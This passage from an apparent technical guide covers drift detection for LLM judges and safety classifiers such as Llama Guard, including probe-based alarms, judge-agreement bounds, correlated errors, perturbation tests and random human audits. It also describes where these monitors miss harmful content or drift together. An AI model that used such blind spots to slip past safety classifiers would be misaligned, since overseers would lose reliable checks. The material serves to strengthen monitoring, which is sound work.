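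The method needs only verdicts from the judge, because the team already has the notes. It also needs labelled examples of every kind of item that now arrives, since reweighting can't make up for a kind that was absent at launch, and it assumes that the standard hasn't changed. The weights are easy to compute when there are only a few topics, but weights based on embeddings can fail without warning, as they did for three of the four classifiers in Leong's tests.

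In practice, prevalence and the mix of items often change together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes an assumption called sparse joint shift. It allows the labels and a few features to change, as long as items with the same label and the same values of those features look as they did before. For example, spam might become more common in English and rarer in German, while the content of spam in each language stays the same.

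If the team knows that language is the feature that changed, it can apply the label-shift correction to each language separately. If it doesn't know which features changed, it can use SEES, a method by Chen and colleagues that searches for them. SEES looks for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the old data match the new inputs. These weights are unique only if the remaining features differ enough between the classes, and uniqueness can't be guaranteed if more than half of all features may shift. On real datasets, SEES reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

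SEES works with a list of features, so a team would first have to describe each text by properties such as language, topic and length. The assumption fails if English spammers change their wording in ways those properties don't capture.

### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a safety classifier's internal activations to estimate where its verdicts depart from a written policy. Like Radharapu and colleagues, they train probes, but use one for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict is a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. The system reverses a verdict if the probe estimates a less than 50% chance that it is correct.

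In tests on three classifiers (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver) and two public datasets of prompts and answers, the corrections raised agreement with the policy in all six combinations. The probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. GPT-5-Nano supplied the policy labels for both training and testing. Against human labels, agreement rose in four of the six combinations and fell in the other two.

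The monitor also uses these probes to raise an alarm. For each kind of verdict, it counts how often the estimated chance that the verdict is correct falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, and adds up any excess over the normal rate with CUSUM charts.

Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm only on Llama Guard 3. They removed ten categories of harm from the probes' training data: cyberattacks, defamation, disinformation, fraud, material harm, mental health, sensitive information, stereotypes, toxic language and violence. After 2,000 ordinary items, they gradually raised one category's share of the traffic to 30% over the next 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs (ten per category), typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the traffic. By then, about 7,300 items had arrived since the category first appeared, including about 420 from that category.

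The monitor also raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. That is within the 30% the design allowed, but the 90 runs were variations on a single stream. All the added categories caused errors, so the tests don't show how often a harmless new topic would set off the alarm.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on Llama Guard's ordinary scores did almost as well. It also detected the new category in all 100 runs, typically when the category made up 13.4% of the traffic, and raised no false alarms. Internal activations therefore added little to detection, but they were much better than scores for finding individual mistakes. On one dataset, probes using Llama Guard's activations caught 70% of the unsafe items it had missed, while probes using only its score caught 22%. Most of the missed items had confident "safe" verdicts, so the score gave little sign of the error.

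The alarm needs no labels while running, but the probes need many beforehand. For the correction tests, GPT-5-Nano labelled 16,422 items from one dataset and 11,708 from the other, and 80% of each set went to training and calibrating the probes. For the alarm tests, the probe data and the traffic came from a shared pool of about 10,000 items. The method also requires access to the classifier's activations, so it doesn't work on a model available only through a provider's API.

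An alarm also doesn't show the new error rate. The average of the probes' estimates equals the true accuracy only if the probes are calibrated on current traffic, and drift can undo that calibration. Sandoval and Topcu therefore respond to an alarm by labelling new items, retraining the probes on them and checking the result on 300 more. This restored the required performance in 79 of 100 cases with at most 1,500 labels each, although recall improved in only 44 of the 79.

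Five longer runs added one category after another, with the reference traffic updated after each repair. Two of these runs ended when a new category, fraud in one and material harm in the other, raised no alarm. By then the earlier categories made up 54% and 43% of the reference traffic, and the new one did not change the counts enough to trigger an alarm. The system requests no labels without an alarm, so a team relying on it would not know how much of the new material had got through.

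## Comparing judges with each other and with themselves

When a team runs two judges on the same items, their disagreements prove that some verdicts are wrong, even if nobody has labelled anything. Suppose the judges disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no items. On each of those 30, exactly one judge is wrong, so they made at least 30 errors between them. Two judges with 90% accuracy would have made only 20, so at least one must be 85% accurate or worse on these items. In general, if d is the share of items on which they disagree,

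accuracy of judge 1 + accuracy of judge 2 ≤ 2 − d.

This holds for any items and any judges. If both judges were 95% accurate against human labels at launch and now disagree on 30% of items, at least one is at least ten points less accurate on current material. The inequality doesn't show which one, or whether the judge changed or the material got harder. It also sets no lower limit on accuracy, since two judges that always agree could both be wrong.

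### No-knowledge alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turned this reasoning into an alarm. The team sets a minimum accuracy for each class of item, and the method searches for an answer key under which every judge meets it:

1. Count how often each judge gave each verdict.
2. Assume that the answer key contains a certain number of items of each class.
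3. Work out how many items of each class each judge could have got right. A judge can't have correctly flagged more posts than it flagged, for example. Such limits are linear equations and inequalities in whole numbers, so a computer can solve them as a linear programme.
4. Repeat this for every possible mix of classes, and raise an alarm if no mix lets all the judges meet the minimum.

Suppose two classifiers must each label at least 90% of harmful posts and at least 90% of harmless posts correctly. Out of the same 100 posts, the first flags 30 and the second flags 15. The second can meet the minimum on harmful posts only if at most 16 posts are harmful. The first passed 70 posts, so it can meet the minimum on harmless posts only if at most 77 are harmless, which means at least 23 are harmful. These two conditions contradict each other, so at least one classifier falls below the minimum,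 whatever the correct labels are.

The alarm cannot be false, because the method tries the true answer key among others, and the search would find that key if every judge met the minimum. A team can therefore run the check daily without correcting for repeated tests. But the guarantee covers only the tested items, and a judge that is 92% accurate in the long run may fall below 90% on 100 posts by chance.

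Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the method on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers. The two graders were GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors, and the required accuracy was more than 50% on each of the three verdicts. GPT-4 chose answer A 5 times, answer B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The panel's counts were 4, 18 and 3. The paper reports an alarm, but these counts don't justify one. If the correct verdicts were 6 wins for A, 14 for B and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 5, 10 and 5 of them, and the panel on 4, 14 and 3, which is more than half in every case.

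Setting the minimum at 70% would trigger the alarm. The panel gave only 4 wins to A and 3 ties, so the key could then contain at most 5 wins for A and 4 ties. GPT-4 gave only 10 wins to B, so the key could contain at most 14 of those. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons.

Total counts can also hide disagreement. Two judges might each choose A ten times and a tie ten times without ever giving the same verdict on the same item. Corrada-Emmanuel describes an extension that detects this by counting pairs of verdicts. Neither the original method nor the extension identifies the faulty judge, and neither raises an alarm if the judges fail in the same way. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) present an earlier version for two classes in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* and stress that the alarm can never prove that the judges work correctly.

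Some errors that two models share show up as contradictions. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had models assess a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and if two models accept the same pair, they share an error. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those look like correct verdicts. On three datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved only 2% to 11% false.

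### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Turning agreement into an estimate of accuracy requires an assumption about how judges err. The classic method is Dawid–Skene estimation, which its inventors used in 1979 to estimate the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses without knowing the correct ones. It assumes that errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If one judge misses a harmful post, another judge is no more likely than usual to miss it. The calculation alternates between guessing the labels and grading the judges:

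1. Guess each item's label, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates as if the guesses were correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

With three judges that are equally accurate on harmful and harmless items, a formula is enough. Let c₁ be twice judge 1's accuracy minus 1, and m₁₂ twice the share of items on which judges 1 and 2 agree minus 1. Independence implies m₁₂ = c₁c₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

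c₁² = m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃.

If judges 1 and 2 agree on 82% of items, and each agrees with judge 3 on 74%, then c₁² = 0.64 and judge 1's accuracy is 90%. (It could also be 10%, so the team has to assume that the judges beat chance.)

Now suppose a new scam makes up 10% of the traffic and all three judges pass it. Their agreement rises to 83.8% and 76.6%. The formula gives judge 1 an accuracy of 91%, although its true accuracy has fallen to 81%.

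A few human labels can help. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, fitted a model of which combinations of classifier scores are typical of each class. They used it to estimate the probability of each label for unlabelled items, and measured the classifiers against those probabilities. With 20 to 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, this reduced the error in the performance estimates by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. The tests included toxic comments from news sites.

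The method models the scores jointly, so it can represent classifiers that err together, but it may need labels to tell a shared error from a correct verdict. It also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. A team monitoring drift would therefore need fresh labels, and a sample of 20 would contain only about two of the new scams.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

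Votes are least independent when they all come from one model. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority verdict. They measured the correlation of errors, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 if the votes on each item are all correct or all wrong. On the adversarial comparisons of LLMBar, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges.

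Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The extra votes changed accuracy very little, but this doesn't show that correlation prevented a gain. The judge was wrong more often than right, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43. The combined results from all the single-model juries are better evidence of correlation's effect. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation were off by 0.8.

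Panels of different models do better, but not by much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correct verdict was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Five Qwen3 votes with a correlation of 0.95 would be worth about 1.04.

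The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Dawid–Skene estimation and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. *CARE* (2026) instead models influences that several judges share.

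Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items that the annotators disagreed on. Kohli's estimates attribute at most about a third of the gap to item difficulty.

Adding judges barely helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges on similar data. Choosing judges that differed from each other worked better. Starting from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two members with weaker but less similar models. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

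Teams often choose judges from different companies for diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed only slightly more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

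Gorbett and colleagues explain why a modest drop in correlation has little effect. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of false claims are accepted by both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each judge's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

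Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one kind of activation probe, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also trained a detector to find false claims among the claims that both probes accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, so it would be least reliable after an input shift.

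### Agreement on surface features

Judges may agree because they respond to the same superficial qualities. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models' answers to 100 writing tasks. One answer pitched a company selling private tutoring in school subjects in China. The judges scored it above 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and projections, but all three missed that China had banned such for-profit tutoring in 2021.

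The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. A leaderboard could therefore look reliable while its judges often disagreed about which of a model's answers were good.

In a further test, the judges had to write down relevant knowledge and build a rubric before scoring. At a temperature of zero, the average correlation between their scores fell from 0.70 to 0.52. Song and colleagues conclude that shared surface cues had inflated the original agreement. Different rubrics could also explain part of the fall. When each judge wrote its own rubric, agreement dropped to about 0.24, and a shared rubric structure accounted for 62% of total agreement.

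In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. If the judges on a panel share a bias like this, voting can't remove it.

### Testing a judge against itself

A team can also test a single judge without labels by changing an item in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict. If the judge compares answers A and B, swapping their order should not change which answer wins. Padding an answer with irrelevant text should not make it win, and a paraphrase should get the same verdict as the original. Two identical answers should tie, and damaging a good answer should lower its score. For all of these tests, repeating the unchanged call shows how much the judge's output varies by chance.

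On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. In the padding test, Yang and colleagues measured a bias of 54.7% for Qwen3 1.7B and about 13% for MiniMax. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones were less sensitive to answer order.

A judge can give consistent verdicts on repeated runs and still favor an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with the answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable, with scores above 0.95 out of 1, but the share of comparisons in which they chose the first answer differed from 50% by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. The difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 points.

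The amount of length bias a tester finds depends on the method. Norman and colleagues correlated verdicts with natural differences in length and found almost no relation for any judge. A padding test measures the bias more directly because it adds text known to be useless.

Small changes in layout can matter too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates such tests. On student essays and on answers from a harmful-content benchmark, extra spaces, blank lines or indentation caused more trouble for four judges than paraphrasing did, though each test used only ten items. No judge was the most stable on every task, so a team should run these tests on its own material.

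The test with identical answers also needs to be paired with a test on different answers, because a judge that called every pair a tie would pass the first. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named after the signal that a light sensor gives in complete darkness, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen judges 102 pairs of identical answers under a neutral and a strict prompt. Neither judge ever preferred one copy. But when the two answers differed, Qwen2.5 32B chose the better one only 58.8% of the time under the strict prompt, compared with 82.4% under the neutral one.

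Blank answers need a separate test. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B correctly declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but chose a winner in all 80 calls where both answers were blank. A fault that makes a product return blank answers could therefore create false wins and losses.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) combines harmless changes and deliberate damage in one auditing tool. One language model generates the altered prompts, rubrics, questions and answers, and another checks them. The table gives results for two judges on three tasks: scoring conversations (MT-Bench), comparing answers based on web searches (Search Arena) and checking school mathematics (GSM8K).

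| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts changed by a repeat | Verdicts changed by a harmless edit | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 53.0% |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0% | 4.0% | 12.2% | 68.9% |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3% | 0.4% | 13.8% | – |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.1% | 2.6% | 8.1% | – |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90.8% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
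| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 67.6% |

Gemma was the more consistent but less accurate judge on MT-Bench. On GSM8K, it was right 90.8% of the time but detected only 9.2% of the damaged answers. A judge that accepts nearly every answer could get these results if most of the original answers were correct.

A judge can give the same verdict repeatedly and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, repeatedly sampled models' answers to difficult science questions. In one set of results, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. None of the label-free tests can show that a stable verdict is correct, as Hassell and colleagues acknowledge.

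### Tracking the results over time

These tools audit a judge at one moment, but a team can repeat the same tests to look for drift:

1. Save a few hundred items together with their altered versions, and check the alterations by hand. Hassell and colleagues found that using a different model to damage the answers changed the detection rate by 7.5 percentage points on average, so generating new alterations each time could look like drift.
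2. At launch, run every test several times with the production prompt, model and parser. Record a separate rate for each test, including how often the judge detects damage.
3. Repeat the tests on a schedule, and apply the same alterations to a sample of new traffic.
4. Monitor each rate with an e-process, and divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests.

As with anchors, a change on the saved items beyond the noise floor means the judge has changed. If a rate changes only on new traffic, the material is the more likely cause. For example, a better model may write pairs of answers that are harder to tell apart, so more verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Disagreement between judges can rise for a similar reason. Song and colleagues found that judges agreed less about stronger models' answers (the correlation between quality and agreement was −0.51).

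A team can monitor a judge's position bias without extra calls. If the code puts the two answers in random order, an unbiased judge should choose the first about half the time. Suppose a provider redirected requests from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on the results of Norman and colleagues, the share of wins for one position would rise from about 50% to 62.5%. With 300 comparisons, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the team would probably notice the change immediately. Repeating the same comparisons might not reveal it, because Flash's judgments are also highly repeatable.

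An average over all the tests could hide a specific fault. In an audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge on MT-Bench, changing the order of the rubric's criteria altered 15.9% of scores, compared with 4.0% when rerunning the judge with no changes. One conversation's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The judge also missed every formatting violation that the audit tool inserted, although it was much better at noticing unmet requirements.

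A judge's flip rate can fall without the judge improving. Under a stricter prompt, a judge may call more ties, which would make it less sensitive to order but also less able to recognise the better answer. The damage tests should reveal this. Like other label-free checks, these tests can't detect a change in the standard.

### Judges that drift together

Comparing judges works best when only one of them changes. Suppose a team runs judges A, B and C, and each pair disagrees on 10% of posts. A and B come from the same provider, and an upgrade makes both start passing a type of harmful post that all three judges used to flag. If these posts make up 8% of traffic, A and B still disagree on 10% of posts, but each now disagrees with C on 18%.

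A monitor that flags whichever judge disagrees most with the others would pick C, the only judge that hasn't changed. The three-judge formula is also wrong. Its accuracy estimate stays at 94.7% for A and B and falls from 94.7% to 85.8% for C, although A and B have each lost eight points. If C had changed in the same way as A and B, disagreement would not have risen.

Judges from different providers can drift for the same reason. Several companies may train on the same new data, or a team may upgrade all its judges on the same day. Users cannot see some of the connections between models. On the questions both got wrong, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

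Comparing each judge with its own past scores avoids assuming that a judge has drifted just because it disagrees with the others. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for coordinating AI agents, compares each judge's current scores with an earlier distribution and suspends a judge whose scores have moved too far. If at least half the judges drift at once, the system recalibrates them all on a held-out set of trusted examples.

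The rule for simultaneous drift is sensible, but its threshold is very high. The system uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms, and sets the threshold at 0.877. A judge could move 80% of its scores to values it had never used before without reaching that threshold. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693, so the alarm could never trigger.

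A team can reduce the risk of joint drift by upgrading one judge at a time. It can also keep an unchanged open-weight judge on its own servers as a reference. The material and the standards for judging it will still change, so more disagreement with the reference doesn't prove that the upgraded judges are worse. When choosing a panel, the team should use its own labelled items to measure how often the judges make the same errors, because coming from different companies is only weak evidence that judges are independent.

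## Random human audits and recalibration

When judges drift together, every label-free check can stay unchanged. People who label a random sample of current items can still find the errors, because the selection doesn't depend on the judge, the topic or the correct verdict.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a team fixes each item's chance of an audit, π, before anyone labels it. Write J for the judge's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for allowed), H for the human label, and R for whether the item is audited (1 or 0). For every item, the team computes

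J + (R / π)(H − J).

If π is 0.03, this equals J 97% of the time and J + (H − J)/0.03 the other 3%. On average it is J + (H − J), which is H. The judge's verdict cancels out, so the judge doesn't have to be accurate, calibrated or independent of other judges. However, π does have to be known and above zero. Appeals and user reports don't meet this condition, because nobody knows how likely a given error was to produce one.

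If every item has the same chance, averaging over all items gives the prediction-powered estimate:

harmful share = (judge's average over all items) + (average of H − J over audited items).

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 10,000 posts, and people audit a random 300. They flag 24 posts that the judge passed (8%) and pass 15 that it flagged (5%). They therefore disagree with the judge on 13% of posts and flag 3 points more overall, so the estimate is 23%. Its 95% margin is

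1.96 × √((0.13 − 0.03²) / 300) ≈ 4 percentage points.

Almost all of this uncertainty is in the correction, so running the judge on a million more posts would barely help. To pin the correction down to 1.5 points, the team needs about 2,200 labels. (About 1,800 are enough if it cares only about these 10,000 posts.)

The 300 human labels alone would have a margin of 4.8 points, so adding the judge narrows it only modestly. A judge that disagreed with people more often could make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. The team can prevent this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight, using the η from the prediction-powered monitor described earlier. The best η is roughly the covariance of H and J divided by the variance of J, here about 0.65, which narrows the margin to 3.7 points. In the language-model test of that monitor, with one human label per step, Zhang and colleagues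 found that adjusting η from past data instead of fixing it at 1 made the alarm sound 11 to 21 steps earlier.

### Slow drift and rare harms

From the same 300 labels, the team estimates the judge's error rate at 13%, plus or minus 3.8 points. If that rate rises by 0.1 points a week, the team won't be able to detect the rise from any single weekly audit. Pooling 13 weeks of audits gives 3,900 labels, and the difference between two quarters then has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Neighbouring quarters would differ by 1.3 points, which the team would often miss, but the first and fourth would differ by 3.9 points, which it would almost certainly notice.

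The best interval between audits also depends on how fast quality moves. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive an approximate rule for audits large enough that sampling error is small:

interval = √(2c / (κq)),

where c is the cost of an audit, q the variance that unrecorded changes add each week, and κ the cost of acting on an inaccurate estimate. If q is four times as large, the team should audit twice as often. They applied the framework to an AI agent that conducts job interviews. After about five weeks, uncertainty about its quality had grown as large as the biggest change they saw after a software release. They caution that this figure is imprecise and depends on a few abrupt changes.

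Estimating recall for rare harms requires far more labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 100 were harmful and the classifier caught 80. A random sample of 300 posts would contain about three harmful ones, which is far too few to estimate recall. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 harmful posts, which means labeling about 6,100 randomly sampled posts.

An audit that finds no harmful items is also weak evidence that few were missed. If people label n items and find none harmful, the true share of harmful items could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If 300 unflagged posts are all harmless, for example, up to 1% of the 9,722 unflagged posts could still be harmful, which would mean 97 missed posts and a recall of only 45%.

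### Auditing some items more often

A team can get more from 300 labels by auditing groups of posts at different rates. The most efficient split makes the number of labels in each group proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of harmful posts. The team has to estimate p from earlier audits. Suppose 15 of the 20 missed posts have borderline scores:

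| Group | Posts | Harmful | Labels | Posts that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 278 | 80 | 83 | 3.3 |
| Unflagged, borderline score | 1,000 | 15 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Unflagged, low score | 8,722 | 5 | 137 | 64 |

This cuts the standard error of the estimated number of harmful posts from 57 to about 25. The standard error for the number of missed posts falls only from about 25 to 22, which is still more than the 20 posts the classifier missed. The audit has about an 8% chance of including any of the five low-scoring harmful posts, and finding one would add 64 to the estimate. The team still can't skip the low-scoring group, because no weight can correct for posts that have no chance of being audited. That is why reviewing only flagged posts hid the investment scams in the earlier example.

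### Adaptive auditing

Audit rates can also adjust as labels arrive. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, call their method AAELI:

1. Audit all items at the same rate until at least 30 labels are available.
2. Use these labels to learn how to predict the human label from the judges' outputs, and how much human labels vary around the prediction.
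3. Give each new item an audit chance proportional to that variation. Keep the chance above a fixed minimum and the average within budget.
4. Draw at random whether to audit the item, and weight its label by one over its chance.
5. For each possible value of the overall average, run a betting game against that value. For 95% confidence, keep the values whose bettors have not turned one dollar into 20.

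The remaining values give an interval that the team can check after every item, stopping as soon as it is narrow enough.

In one test, AAELI estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena. The true rate was about 62%. With help from three cheaper judges, AAELI needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. However, being able to stop at any time requires more labels. A team that needed only one estimate, on a date fixed in advance, could get an interval of the same width from a simple random sample of about 360 labels.

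Simulations tested the intervals with bad judges. In one, all three judges leaned towards the same verdict. In another, the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. In a third, all of them misread the same 8% of items. The intervals still contained the true value throughout the run in more than 95% of repetitions. The third case would mislead any method that infers accuracy from agreement between judges, but here bad judges only widen the interval.

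In the simulations, auditing the items on which judges disagreed most was markedly worse than auditing at random, while auditing those on which they were least certain was about as good. Auditing at AAELI's learned rates required 10.4% fewer labels than auditing at random. AAELI's way of combining the labels with the judges' outputs made a larger difference, requiring 36% fewer labels than the standard prediction-powered method when both audited at random.

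AAELI assumes that the mix of items, the judges' behaviour and the standard stay fixed, and that human labels contain no errors. A team looking for drift could run it from scratch each quarter and compare the intervals, but a change during a quarter would invalidate the guarantee. The prediction-powered monitor doesn't need the mix of items to stay fixed.

### AURA

Other methods use human labels to correct individual verdicts. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a person would agree with each choice a judge makes between two answers. It trains a small network on the choices that people have checked, then extends the evidence to similar comparisons. It reverses choices that it classifies as wrong and sends uncertain ones to people to check.

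| Judge, coding questions | Accuracy before | With AURA | Labels for AURA | Best simpler method | Labels for simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 67.2% | 101 | 63.2% | 590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 77.7% | 279 | 59.2% | 1,777 |

The gain for Qwen was large but varied by almost 10 points between runs. All the simpler methods made GPT-5.4's verdicts less accurate, so needing fewer labels than they did is only weak evidence in the method's favor.

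AURA's savings depend on the assumption that a judge is about equally reliable on comparisons that the network places close together. In simulations, the gains shrank when right and wrong verdicts were harder to separate. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full system raised accuracy from 63.6% to 66.9%, but accuracy fell to 53.4% without the step that passes evidence between comparisons. Choosing which items people check mattered much less, since random choices still gave 66.4%.

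The theory behind AURA shows that its estimates converge under certain conditions, but not that they converge to the correct values. The checked items are also a poor sample for measuring accuracy, because the system picks them for their uncertainty and doesn't track each item's chance of being selected. A team that uses AURA therefore still needs a separate random audit to test whether AURA's corrections keep working after the judge or the material changes.

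### Netflix's weekly routine

Kong and colleagues describe a production routine for the judges that check Netflix's recommendation notes. Each week the team draws about 300 notes from three groups: notes that passed at the first attempt, notes that passed after revision, and notes that the system dropped. The team samples newer titles more heavily, because drift is most likely there, and keeps the split the same each week. At least three trained raters label every note, and the majority label counts as correct.

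The team then scores the judge and each rater against the majority on three measures: the share of bad notes rejected, the share of good notes passed, and how often the judge rejects a bad note for the right reason. On each measure, the judge must satisfy

judge's score ≥ (raters' average score) − 2 × (standard deviation of raters' scores).

The judge's score must be no more than two standard deviations below the raters' mean. If three raters score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the judge needs at least 0.80. In a week with harder notes, when the raters score 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, it needs only 0.65. This avoids penalizing the judge for notes that people also find difficult, but careless rating lowers the threshold too. With only three raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate. The team applies the rule to the whole sample and again to new titles alone.

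A score below the threshold triggers an alert, and the rubric is retuned. A language model rewrites it using the notes on which the judge and raters disagreed and the notes that both rejected for different reasons. The process keeps the version that does best on a validation set, where rejecting bad notes counts three times as much as each of the other measures. People review the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one for rollback.

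The judge stayed above the threshold in every week of a five-week trial, so no alert triggered retuning in production. The reviewers still found problems that the scores didn't reflect, such as notes that met every criterion but read oddly. When such a pattern recurs, experts revise the guidelines for both raters and judges.

The paper also suggests that a lasting fall in the pass rate of first drafts indicates a change in the writing model rather than the judge, but a harsher judge could cause the same fall.

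### How recalibration can hide drift

A corrected average can stay accurate while the judge gets worse. Suppose the judge in the first example later wrongly passes 15% of all posts and wrongly flags 12%. It still flags 20%, people still flag 3 points more, and the estimate is still 23%. But disagreement has risen from 13% to 27%, and the share of flags that are correct has fallen from 75% to 40%. The only sign of this in the corrected figure is that its margin of error has grown from 4 points to 6. Moving the threshold until the judge flags 23% of posts would also hide the problem. A team should therefore report the disagreement rate, split into misses and false flags, next to the corrected figure.

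Retuning can also move the baseline. If the team measures each drop in performance from the level the last retuning restored, small losses can add up unnoticed, as in bio-creep. A retuned judge can even do worse than the original when the material it judges changes, as the experiments with prompt revision showed.

To catch this, a team needs a sealed test set that it never uses for tuning. Netflix adds its weekly labels to the pool for training and validation, so it can't use them as an independent test afterwards. A team with 300 labels a week could set aside 50 at random, which gives 650 a quarter, enough to measure an error rate of 13% to within about 2.6 points. The team should test the current judge, the retuned one and, if it still runs, the launch version on the same sealed items. The set becomes a little less independent each time the team uses it to choose between candidates, so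 it also needs fresh items.

### Errors in the human labels

Random selection removes bias in which items people see, but not errors in what they decide. Suppose reviewers mislabel 10% of items, independently of the judge. If the judge's true error rate is d, the measured disagreement is

0.9d + 0.1(1 − d).

A disagreement of 13% then means the judge is wrong on less than 4% of items. When harms are rare, even careful reviewers can distort the result. If 1% of posts are harmful and reviewers wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, false alarms outnumber harmful posts about two to one. Collecting more labels of the same quality won't fix either problem.

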